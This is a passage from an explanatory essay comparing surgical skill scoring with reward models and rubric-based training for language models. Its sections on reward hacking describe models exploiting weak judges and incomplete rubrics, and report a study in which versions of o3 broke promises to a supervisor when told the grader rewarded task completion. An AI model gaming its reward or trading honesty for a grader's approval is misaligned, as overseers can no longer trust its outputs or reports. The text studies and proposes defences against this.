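Dang and colleagues also gave programs the experts' written comments along with the video. A comment that a trainee was rough with the tissue nearly reveals the score for respect for tissue. When the programs were given frames taken at regular intervals, adding the comments reduced one program's error from 0.47 to 0.34 but raised another's from 0.51 to 0.76. Dang and colleagues report these results separately and warn that the comments may contain information about the scores. Using comments also saves experts little time, because they must still watch the clip and write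 them.

### Errors that fall on particular surgeons

A program can be accurate on average but treat some groups of surgeons unfairly. In *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) looked for such bias in SAIS, a system that labels short clips of robotic suturing as low or high skill. They trained it on operations by 19 surgeons at the University of Southern California, then tested it there and at hospitals in Germany and Houston.

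Underskilling is when the system wrongly labels good work as low skill, and overskilling is when it wrongly labels poor work as high skill. Underskilling was measured by how often the human raters agreed with the system's low-skill labels. The table shows the results for driving the needle through tissue. Surgeons counted as experts if they had done more than 100 robotic operations.

| Low-skill labels that were correct | Novices | Experts |
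|---|---|---|
| USC | 85% | 75% |
| Houston | 57% | 80% |

The low-skill labels were less reliable for experts at USC, but much less reliable for novices in Houston. Checking only at USC would have missed the problem in Houston. Reliability also varied with the size of the patient's prostate. In Houston, 73% of the system's low-skill labels for needle grasping were correct in operations on smaller prostates, compared with 88% for larger ones.

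Some of these gaps could arise even if the system is equally accurate for both groups. Suppose it correctly labels 80% of good clips and 80% of poor clips, whoever is operating. If 60% of novices' clips and 43% of experts' clips are poor, 86% of the low-skill labels for novices will be correct, but only 75% of those for experts. That almost exactly matches the gap at USC. The same effect would explain the Houston gap only if novices had fewer poor clips than experts, which seems unlikely. But the Houston recordings came from only five surgeons, so the gap there may reflect one or two individuals.

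As a remedy, Kiyasseh and colleagues had human raters mark the parts of each low-skill clip that justified the low score. They then trained the system to predict both the score and which frames mattered. For needle driving at USC, this raised the share of correct low-skill labels by up to 32% for the worst-affected group, and overall accuracy improved slightly. The gains were smaller in Germany and less consistent in Houston.

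The main advantage of training with explanations over other remedies was that it reduced both underskilling and overskilling bias. For the needle-grasping system at USC, it reduced them by 3.0% and 4.0%, respectively. Training on extra data reduced underskilling bias by 3.7% but increased overskilling bias by 6.7%.

Human explanations can direct a system to the right frames, but they can't correct the standard the raters apply. Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, explain that raters gave surgeons a low needle-handling score if they grasped the needle three or more times. If that rule is unfair to surgeons with awkward cases, marking each grasp will teach the system to apply the rule more consistently.

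The rule for settling disagreements also affects what the system learns. When raters disagreed, the researchers kept the lowest score. If two raters each independently mismarked 10% of good clips as poor, this rule would mark 19% of good clips as poor. It would also catch nearly all the poor clips, so the rule makes sense if missing poor technique is the worse mistake.

### Measurements that bypass raters

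Surgical robots record enough data to measure some aspects of performance without a rater. Liu, Shields and colleagues (2025), in *Early learning curve changes in objective performance indicators during robotic cholecystectomy*, used measurements such as how long the robot's arms moved, how fast the camera moved and how long the instruments were idle. From idle time, they estimated that an experienced keyhole surgeon became proficient with the robot after 22 gallbladder removals. Li, AbuHasan and colleagues (2025), in *Objective performance indicators during robotic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass distinguish experienced from trainee*, report that such measurements separated two experienced surgeons from six trainees in 31 operations. Employees of Intuitive, which makes the robot, co-wrote both papers.

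A measurement's ability to separate experts from trainees is weak evidence that it matters to patients. *Association between objective performance indicators and patient outcomes in robotic surgery* (2025) reviews nine studies that provide better evidence by linking measurements to blood loss, length of hospital stay, recovery of bladder control, whether cancer remained at the cut edge, and other results. The measurements and clinical information about the patient and disease together also predicted outcomes better than the clinical information alone.

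The review also counts operating time as an outcome, but a link with operating time is less impressive because operating time includes idle time. Difficult anatomy could also both slow the instruments and harm the patient, and it could confound human ratings in a similar way. The reviewers call for studies across more hospitals, specialties and robots.

These measurements avoid raters' biases, but people still have to choose what to measure and decide what counts as good. In Liu and colleagues' study, the camera moved faster as experience grew, but moving it faster wouldn't by itself make a surgeon safer. Motion data can also miss the effect on tissue. In the trials that Hu and colleagues examined closely, the program using motion data tended to raise its score as the surgeon pulled the needle through, probably because the movement was smooth. The program using video lowered its score at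 the same moments, when the tissue was often visibly stretching.

### What a reward model has in common

An automated surgical rater and a reward model trained on a few experts' average scores both learn to imitate that average, including any biases the experts share. More scores from the same experts won't reveal those biases, so a developer should have some answers scored by experts who did not contribute to the training data.

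Testing a reward model on new answers from the language model whose answers it was trained on is like testing a surgical program on new trials by surgeons already in its training data. Training the language model changes how it writes, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those the experts saw. Answers from other language models, or from later versions of the same one, are a harder and more relevant test.

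For a reward model, answer length is a useful equivalent of operating time. If ranking answers from longest to shortest matches the experts' ranking as well as the reward model does, the developer has little evidence that the model has learned anything beyond length. The developer can also compare errors across groups of answers, for instance by checking whether the model scores equally correct answers lower when they are written in plain language than in technical language.

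The error rates of surgical scoring programs don't apply directly to reward models, which are trained on far more data. Surgical programs learn from a few dozen or a few hundred recordings, often from a handful of people. Reward models usually start from a language model trained on a vast amount of text, then train on thousands of judgments. The additional data should make reward models better at recognizing good answers, but it also gives them more ways to predict an expert's score without judging the answer's quality. For example, if the experts mostly preferred answers from one language model, a reward model could learn to reward that model's style even when the answer is wrong.

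## What happens when people or models are trained on a score

The surgeons in the outcome studies weren't training to raise their scores. A score that predicts outcomes well in those conditions can stop doing so once it becomes a target, because training can raise it through anything that affects it, including the raters' mistakes. In the Michigan bypass study, for example, the best-rated surgeons were also the fastest, so a slow surgeon who learned to hurry might get a higher rating without becoming safer.

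When training raises a model's reward without achieving what the reward stands for, developers call it reward hacking.

### Picking the best of many answers

Suppose a model's medical answers range in quality from 1 to 5, with every level equally common. A judge model gives 99% of them the right score. The other 1% are confident nonsense with a quality of 1, but the judge scores them 6. Score and quality still correlate at 0.94 across all the answers, so the judge would look excellent in a validation study. A study of 50 answers would have about a 60% chance of including no confident nonsense.

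Now suppose the developer generates several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner | Chance that nonsense wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 2.98 | 1% |
| 10 | 4.99 | 4.51 | 10% |
| 100 | 5.63 | 2.46 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 6.00 | 1.00 | Almost 100% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers works well, but choosing from 100 gives worse results than taking an answer at random, even though the average score keeps rising. One answer in 100 is confident nonsense that outscores the rest, so a batch of 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of containing at least one, which then gets chosen.

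Some scoring errors do less harm. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, choosing the top score still improves quality on average. With a correlation of 0.6 between score and quality, the top-scoring answer out of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in score and about 1.5 above average in quality. The dangerous errors lift a bad answer above all the good ones, and they can be so rare that they barely affect the correlation.

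Training has the same effect more gradually. In a group of 16 answers, there is a 15% chance that at least one is confident nonsense. When one is, it gets the highest score in the group, so the algorithm makes similar answers slightly more likely, and later groups contain more of them. According to *RubricArmor*, Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that optimizing a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a "gold" reward model, which stood in for the true goal.

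### Coaching surgeons toward higher scores

The nearest surgical equivalent is video coaching, in which an expert reviews a recording with the surgeon and suggests changes. *Video Killed the Radio Star* (Anderson, Gillanders and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 randomized trials with 382 participants. Coached participants finished with skill scores 0.71 standard deviations higher than the controls' (confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04), which would put the average coached participant ahead of about 76% of the controls. They also improved more than the controls during the trial, by 0.98 standard deviations (0.61 to 1.35).

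Some of that gain may come from getting any feedback at all. The difference in final scores was 1.58 standard deviations when the controls got no specific feedback, but 0.58 when they got individual feedback without the video. In the largest trial, which had 71 students practice stitching, those who watched their recordings with an expert did not do significantly better than those who watched alone.

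The trials provide little evidence about patients, because their main outcome was a skill score and 11 of them used simulated operations. *Comprehensive Surgical Coaching Enhances Surgical Skill in the Operating Room* used real operations but measured safety by counting errors on the recordings.

In *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), software analyzed each recorded gallbladder removal and produced a report that included a score for the critical view of safety. A coach then discussed the report with the surgeon in a 30-minute session. Nine surgeons received this coaching and nine studied on their own, and each surgeon performed five operations.

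| | Coached, first to fifth operation | Self-taught, first to fifth operation |
|---|---|---|
| Median overall rating | 31 to 40 | 34 to 38 |
| Surgeons with a satisfactory critical view | 1 to 7 | 0 to 1 |
| Adverse events during surgery | 16 to 15 | 8 to 16 |

The coached surgeons became much better at achieving the critical view. They could hardly have faked this, because showing the view requires the dissection that makes the operation safer. But adverse events, mostly bleeding, did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial was far too small to show whether coaching prevents bile duct injuries. These occur in 0.3% to 1.5% of gallbladder removals, so the 45 operations in each group would produce fewer than one injury on average.

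Idle time, which this trial also measured, can be a misleading proxy for skill. The coached surgeons' median idle time rose from 411 seconds in the first operation to 700 in the last. Studies of robotic surgery have used falling idle time as a sign of growing proficiency, but these surgeons may have been pausing to check the anatomy.

According to Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, the finding that skill ratings predicted complications led to a coaching program for surgeons in the state. The program ran from 2015 to 2018, and many participants said they had changed how they operated. Participants' operations became about 14 minutes shorter, but their complication rate did not change significantly. The relative risk was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.17, so the program may still have helped. Surgeons weren't randomly assigned to it, which makes the result harder to interpret.

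No trial seems to have shown that video coaching improves patients' outcomes. The best evidence that training can improve them comes from simulator practice. *Simulation-based mastery learning improves patient outcomes in laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair* (Zendejas, Cook and colleagues, 2011) randomly assigned 50 residents either to standard training or to practice on a simulator until they matched expert performance. Reaching that level took a median of 16 simulated repairs. In real operations afterwards, the simulator group scored higher on a version of GOALS (21.9 against 18.3 out of 30) and had fewer complications during and after surgery.

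In that trial, scores and patients' results both improved. But the complications included fairly minor ones, such as difficulty urinating, and the residents had practiced the whole repair rather than only what GOALS raters notice.

### Why trainees rarely game OSATS

Nobody seems to have measured how often trainees game OSATS, but it is probably rare. A trainee who rushed to look efficient could injure a patient, and the supervisor would probably step in. Trainees also usually share the raters' goal that they become good surgeons. A developer can't assume that a model in training shares the developer's goal, because the reward itself shapes how the model behaves.

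Trainees also get few chances to discover what fools a rater. Each surgeon in the trial by Wu and colleagues performed five operations. The medical training set that Gunjal and colleagues used has about 20,000 questions. With 16 answers to each, one pass produces about 320,000 scored answers, so a trick that works once in 10,000 attempts would work about 32 times.

A coach also gives a trainee more than a score. Periop Leader (2025) describes a simulation trial in which students learned more from human instructors than from software alone, even when the instructors only repeated the software's prompts. Students did best when instructors used the software's findings but adapted their coaching to each student. A coach can explain a low score or point out that following the rubric would be a mistake in a particular case, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model only the reward.

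These protections could weaken if more depended on the score. For example, surgeons who needed a good score for certification would have more reason to record only easy cases or to practice whatever impresses raters.

### How a rubric reward trains a model

Once a judge model has scored a group of answers against the rubric, the usual training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

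advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Rewards of 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.82 give the same advantages. So once a model's answers are all similarly good, tiny differences in the judge's scores affect training as much as large differences did before. Those tiny differences could be mostly noise, as could the small differences in the scores crowds gave to surgeons of similar skill.

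Gunjal and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared it with having the judge rate answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on the HealthBench medical conversations and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

They also found that having the judge read the rubric and give one overall rating worked better than adding up weighted criteria, just as global scales did somewhat better than checklists in surgery. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than a separate rubric for each question because it left out what mattered in the particular case, just as GOALS, which is also generic, leaves out the critical view.

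However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers after training. If the model had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, its test score would have been inflated too. The multiple-choice result largely avoids this problem, but the gain there was much smaller.

### Hacking the judge and hacking the rubric

Some of the same researchers later studied this problem directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a similar model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models regraded the answers. The researchers then calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met was rejected by the whole panel.

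With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weaker judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, but that agreement was measured on answers that had not yet been optimized against it. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

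Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted content that was related to the criterion but didn't match it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion atomic if it makes a single yes-or-no claim. Splitting multi-part criteria into atomic ones should prevent some of the false credit.

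A stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. On medical questions, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 85.8% of the time, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time. The table shows how training with the stronger judge changed the panel's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
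|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause was the balance of the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. At those weights, the rise adds about 13 percentage points to the reward and the fall removes about 0.2. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

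This evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. The panel members were also models, so they may share faults that human experts would notice. But the result fits the warning by Ilgen and colleagues that checklists can reward thoroughness over competence. As a measurement tool, GOALS only failed to record whether a surgeon had achieved the critical view, whereas training on an incomplete rubric made the model worse at things the rubric neglected.

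### Repairing rubric rewards

Several groups proposed fixes in 2026. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model only for criteria that need interpretation. If a criterion concerns something a computer can check, such as a number or a time, another model extracts it from the answer and an ordinary program compares it with the correct value. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake.

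Yu and colleagues also stop optional criteria from making up for failures on essential ones. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. A surgical rubric needs the same kind of rule for the critical view.

Yu and colleagues trained models on three sets of questions about images. The models averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 tests, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for models rewarded only for checkable final answers. The gains are modest, and medical conversations usually contain less that a program can check. Zeroing the reward for answers that fail an essential criterion also means that the algorithm learns nothing from a question when every answer in the group fails.

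*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model doesn't keep training on the same rubric. This may make individual criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that the rubric is missing. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

Other work aims to detect reward hacking early. *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger judge grade the model alongside the training judge every 20 steps, and treats a large gap between their scores as a sign of hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge and observe when the model starts to exploit them. Their method resembles the playback-speed experiments with crowds.

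Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. With the weaker judge, this likelihood stopped rising at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

### Models that follow the grader

Training reinforces whatever a grader overrates, so reward hacking can occur even when a model has no information about its grader. But a model that can infer what the grader rewards may do that instead of what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training encourages this, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

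The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that made them choose between finishing it and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

The later version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later version's honesty therefore depended much more on which grader the documents described, and its written reasoning often made this explicit.

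The models lacked safety training, so released models may behave differently. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. But Højmark and colleagues point out that this tendency may be hard to train away. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can score as well as one that shares the developer's aims, so the reward can't distinguish between them.

### Surgical robots

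No published study seems to have trained a surgical robot on a predicted OSATS score. Hu and colleagues built their real-time OSATS predictor to give surgeons feedback. Robots can learn instead from demonstrations, as in *Surgical WAM* (2026), or from a hand-written reward, like the one for a simulated needle in *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method* (2026).

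*Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training on a skill score, but it uses a model's judgment of progress rather than skill. If a robot is rewarded only for success, lifting a needle and then dropping it counts the same as never touching it. A model that interprets images therefore gives credit for partial progress by identifying the furthest stage the robot reached in each recorded attempt and when it got there. The robot then learns mainly from its actions around that moment. The table shows average success on five simulated tasks.

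| Feedback | Success |
|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 12.3% |
| One rating per attempt | 27.9% |
| Choices between pairs of attempts | 35.0% |
| Score for how well images match the task description | 52.1% |
| Furthest stage and time reached | 75.2% |

These methods differed in more than the type of feedback. When only the image model's output changed, the average success rate was 84.2% with stages and times and 76.8% with a single rating. On a physical robot that picked up blocks, the new method succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 when the model scored every frame.

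The image model identified the exact stage in only 33% to 58% of simulated attempts, depending on the task, but the robot couldn't learn to exploit its errors. The model judged a fixed set of recordings once, before the robot's own practice began, and new attempts earned a reward only for actual success.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned score to choose between robot control programs rather than to train them. One model generates video of what the robot would do, and another labels each run a success or a failure. Researchers can then test the most promising programs on a real robot. A program could score highest because of errors in the generated video or the labels, so the real test is an important safeguard.

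### Which surgical findings survive optimization

The surgical findings about missing criteria and shared biases matter even more in training, because the model learns to produce whatever the score overrates. The arguments for specific criteria and for safety items that other strengths can't outweigh still apply.

A score that is reliable and predicts patients' outcomes well may not stay that way once people or models are trained on it, because researchers tested it on people who hadn't trained to maximize it. Training can make previously rare mistakes common. Random errors average out only while a reward model is learning from many ratings. Once its training ends, any remaining errors stay in the model, so it will overrate the same kind of answer every time.

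A developer therefore needs to repeat the validation during training, on the current model's highest-scoring answers. If independent experts' ratings stop improving while the reward keeps rising, the developer should stop training and find out what the model has learned to exploit.

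## Ways to obtain a reward from experts

A developer can ask experts to score performances, choose the better of two, demonstrate the task, or explain their judgments in an interview. Each request draws on a different ability, so it can reveal a different part of what an expert knows.

| What the expert does | What it can reach | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scores one performance | Recognition of quality, including cues the expert can't name | Experts use the scale differently, and one impression affects every item |
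| Chooses between two performances | The same recognition, including differences too small to change a score | It gives an order but no standard and no reasons |
| Demonstrates the task | Skill the expert can use but not describe | Many different aims could explain the same behavior |
| Explains under structured questioning | Knowledge the expert could state but usually doesn't | It misses what words can't convey, and experts may misreport what they rely on |

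### Choosing between two performances

To score clips out of 5, a surgeon needs a stable idea of what a 3 looks like. Asking the surgeon to pick the better of two clips removes that need, and can also separate two clips that both deserve a 4.

Malpani and colleagues (2015) tried this with suturing and knot tying. They divided each performance into segments and asked experts and untrained crowd workers which of two segments was better. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55 among the experts and 0.41 among the crowd. The researchers trained one program on each group's choices, with an accuracy of 89% for the experts' program and 85% for the crowd's. They then converted the predicted choices into a percentile for each segment and a score for the whole task. The expert-based and crowd-based task scores were equivalent to within two points on a scale from 6 to 30. A trainee can also use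 the segment scores to see which part of the task went badly, which a single overall score doesn't show.

Doughty, Damen and Mayol-Cuevas (2018), in *Who's Better?*, trained a program to rank whole videos. It gives each video a score, f, and training reduces this loss for every pair:

loss = max(0, 1 − f(better video) + f(worse video))

The loss is zero when the better video scores at least one point higher than the other. The program ordered 70% of pairs of surgical videos correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It did somewhat better on rolling dough (79%) and drawing (83%).

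Doughty and colleagues treated the surgical video with the higher JIGSAWS score in each pair as the better one. Those scores came from one expert, and no surgeon compared the videos. For the everyday tasks, four crowd workers compared each pair, and the researchers counted a video as better only when all four agreed. The workers all agreed on just 34% of the dough-rolling pairs, so the accuracy figures leave out most of the close calls. Neither study tested whether the same experts agree more when comparing videos than when scoring them.

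Doctors find choosing hard too. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians independently chose between two chatbot answers to each of 7,034 medical questions. All three agreed on 55.2% of the questions, and kappa was 0.47. With only two options, kappa could be at most about 0.40 at that rate of unanimity, so the physicians may also have been able to call a tie. Only 60% to 64% of their choices matched the preferences of the ordinary users who had first rated the answers.

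### From choices to scores

Researchers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each performance a strength, s, and predicts how often experts will prefer one to another:

P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The reward is the natural logarithm of the strength, r = ln s. Substituting this into the equation gives the formula that reward models use, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

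Suppose experts prefer clip A to clip B in 20 of 30 comparisons, and clip B to clip C in 20 of 30. A's strength must be twice B's, because 2 / (2 + 1) = 20/30, and B's must be twice C's for the same reason. If C has a strength of 1, B has 2 and A has 4. The rewards are 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. The model also predicts that experts would prefer A to C 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of the time, although nobody has compared those two clips.

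A developer can check that prediction. If experts are evenly split between A and C, a single scale doesn't describe their judgments. They may have preferred A to B for its gentleness and B to C for its speed. In the extreme case, experts prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 20 choices to 10. The model then has to give all three clips the same score, which hides the experts' clear preferences.

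Multiplying every strength by ten changes none of the predictions, so the scores have no natural zero and no pass mark. If clips A, B and C all show gallbladder removals in which the surgeon cut before establishing the critical view of safety, clip A still gets the highest reward. An expert who thinks both clips in a pair are dangerous cannot record that by choosing one.

One remedy is to include in the comparisons a clip that a panel has judged barely acceptable. A performance that usually loses to it is probably below standard. But this works only if experts let a missing safety step decide their choice, and an expert impressed by quick, neat technique might not. It is safer to ask experts whether each performance, taken on its own, was dangerous.

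### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train a model to imitate them. Lyu and colleagues tried this with 3,000 medical questions from HealthBench. A language model wrote three answers to each question, guided by the rubric and a physician's ideal answer, and a smaller model learned to imitate them. The smaller model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting improvement. This illustrates the risk that a model will copy good answers without learning what makes them good, although answers written entirely by physicians might have worked better.

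Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an expert's aim by looking for a reward that would make the expert's behavior the best choice. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behavior that earns a given reward. A typical algorithm guesses a reward, works out the best behavior under that guess, compares it with what the expert did, and adjusts the guess until the two match. In principle, this could capture some of a surgeon's manual skill, because nobody has to describe it.

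A reward is hard to infer from behavior because many rewards fit the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, since no choice is better than another. Even after such trivial answers are ruled out, a wide range of rewards still fits.

For example, suppose a surgeon spends five extra minutes establishing the critical view, which lowers the chance of a bile duct injury from 1% to 0.2%. If each minute subtracts 1 point from the reward and an injury subtracts L points, the surgeon's choice makes sense when 0.008 × L is more than 5, so L must be above 625. Suppose a robot trained on the recovered reward could also take an X-ray of the bile ducts, which would use 20 minutes and lower the risk by another 0.1 percentage points. The X-ray is worthwhile only if L is above 20,000. The robot would therefore skip it if L were 1,000 and take it if L were 1,000,000, although both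 values explain the surgeon's behavior equally well.

More varied demonstrations would narrow the range. If the surgeon had the chance to take that X-ray and declined, L is probably below 20,000. But this assumes that the surgeon chose well. If the surgeon skipped the X-ray out of habit, the algorithm will infer that injuries matter less than they do.

Experts' demonstrations can also fall short of experts' own criteria. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compares physicians' answers to HealthBench questions with deliberately poor answers that a model wrote to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated question. The physician-written rubrics favored the physicians' answers only about 60% of the time. Similarly, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the product beat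 doctors who had unlimited time and web access. The scores alone can't establish whether physicians leave out things their patients need or their rubrics ask for things a good doctor would sensibly skip.

### Asking experts to explain

OpenAI asks physicians to review examples of its model's medical answers, describe the ideal behavior and identify patterns that tend to cause problems, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. Interviewers question surgeons about recordings in a similar way.

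Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, turned such explanations into a reward. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, wanted to train a small model to rewrite people's questions so that a search system would find the right documents. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 and explained each grade. They considered whether the rewrite kept the original meaning, kept important names and numbers, was specific, and was well formed.
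2. The researchers made these four considerations into weighted criteria for a judge model.
3. They compared the judge's scores with expert grades they had held back, to check that it ranked good rewrites above poor ones.
4. They trained the model on a blend of the judge's score and an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

Without any rewriting, the answer appeared in the first three search results for 71.9% of questions. Training on the automatic measure alone left this at 71.9%, and adding the experts' rubric raised it to 73.6–74.0%, depending on the rubric's weight. Two outside judge models, which did not use the rubric, also rated the final answers slightly higher.

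The gain is small but consistent, though it is less clear that expertise produced it. The training and test questions came from a general-knowledge dataset rather than finance, and a careful lay person might have written the same four criteria. The main comparison did not include a reward based on a rubric written without experts. Still, the study shows that about 100 graded examples can be enough to build and check a usable rubric, at least for a narrow task.

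### How physicians wrote and applied HealthBench's rubrics

HealthBench is a much larger attempt to write down expert judgment. OpenAI released it in 2025 after working with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, its 5,000 conversations came from synthetic generation and from people trying to make models fail. The physicians' rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Each describes something to look for in an answer and is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things the answer should avoid.

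To measure agreement, OpenAI had physicians mark whether answers met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two who graded at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Kappa is therefore just under 0.4, slightly lower than for physicians choosing between answers in *ClinAlign*.

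Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this, accounting for only 2.4% of the variation in the grades. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate stable differences of opinion from inconsistency.

Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked details that someone could have supplied. They disagreed on 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and on 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. A developer may get more agreement by adding the missing details to a question than by rewriting the rubric. But this kind of ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain.

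These figures cover only the general criteria. Criteria written for one conversation are far more common. They made up 85% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench rubrics to Google's AI summaries. Physicians might agree more about whether an answer gives a particular dose than about whether it seeks enough context, but HealthBench's agreement data don't include this comparison.

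In practice, the grader is a model, GPT-4.1. *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded physicians' average agreement in five of HealthBench's seven themes. It is therefore about as consistent with physicians as they are with each other, which is a fairly low standard.

Later benchmarks change the design. HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its scores as adjusted for length, because longer answers can otherwise have an advantage. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese counterpart, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria gets no credit, a threshold that physicians helped set. This stops an answer from earning points for a few easy criteria, but an answer can still pass without meeting the one that matters for safety.

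### Do experts write better rubrics than models?

Physicians' time is expensive, so several groups have asked whether a model could write the rubric instead. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small models. Each model wrote eight answers to a medical question, combined them into one, and turned that into a rubric of at least five yes-or-no criteria. The reward was the share of these criteria that an answer met. For two of the three models, training with these rubrics worked about as well as training with the physicians' HealthBench rubrics.

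This result is stronger because the researchers tested the models on 500 other HealthBench conversations using physicians' rubrics. The models trained on physicians' rubrics did no better in two cases out of three, even though their training used the same kind of criteria as the test.

But the test can detect only what experts add that physicians wrote down and that the judge model, GPT-4o, could recognize. As in the study by Gunjal and colleagues, the same judge had also scored answers during training. Small models also often make basic mistakes, such as failing to say when to see a doctor, that almost any sensible rubric would correct.

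Skalnes and colleagues found signs of this with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Terra. They had it edit its answers to 105 HealthBench questions to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric, then checked how many of the physicians' criteria the answers newly met. With the best of three sets of model-written rubrics, the edited answers met only 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had failed. The other two sets produced no significant gain. When the researchers instead made answers fail the model-written rubrics, the answers no longer met 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met before.

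Model-written rubrics therefore seem useful for detecting when an answer has become worse, but much less useful for making a good answer better by physicians' standards. This is likely because both kinds of rubric contain the same obvious points, which a strong model already covers, but differ in their remaining criteria. The physicians' remaining criteria aren't necessarily better, since editing answers to satisfy physicians also barely raised their scores on the model-written rubrics.

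Lyu and colleagues directly compared model-drafted rubrics with physician-corrected ones. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each of their 7,034 questions, a physician corrected it, and a second physician checked the changes. The researchers trained a small model on each version.

| Test | Before training | Model-drafted rubrics | Physician-edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
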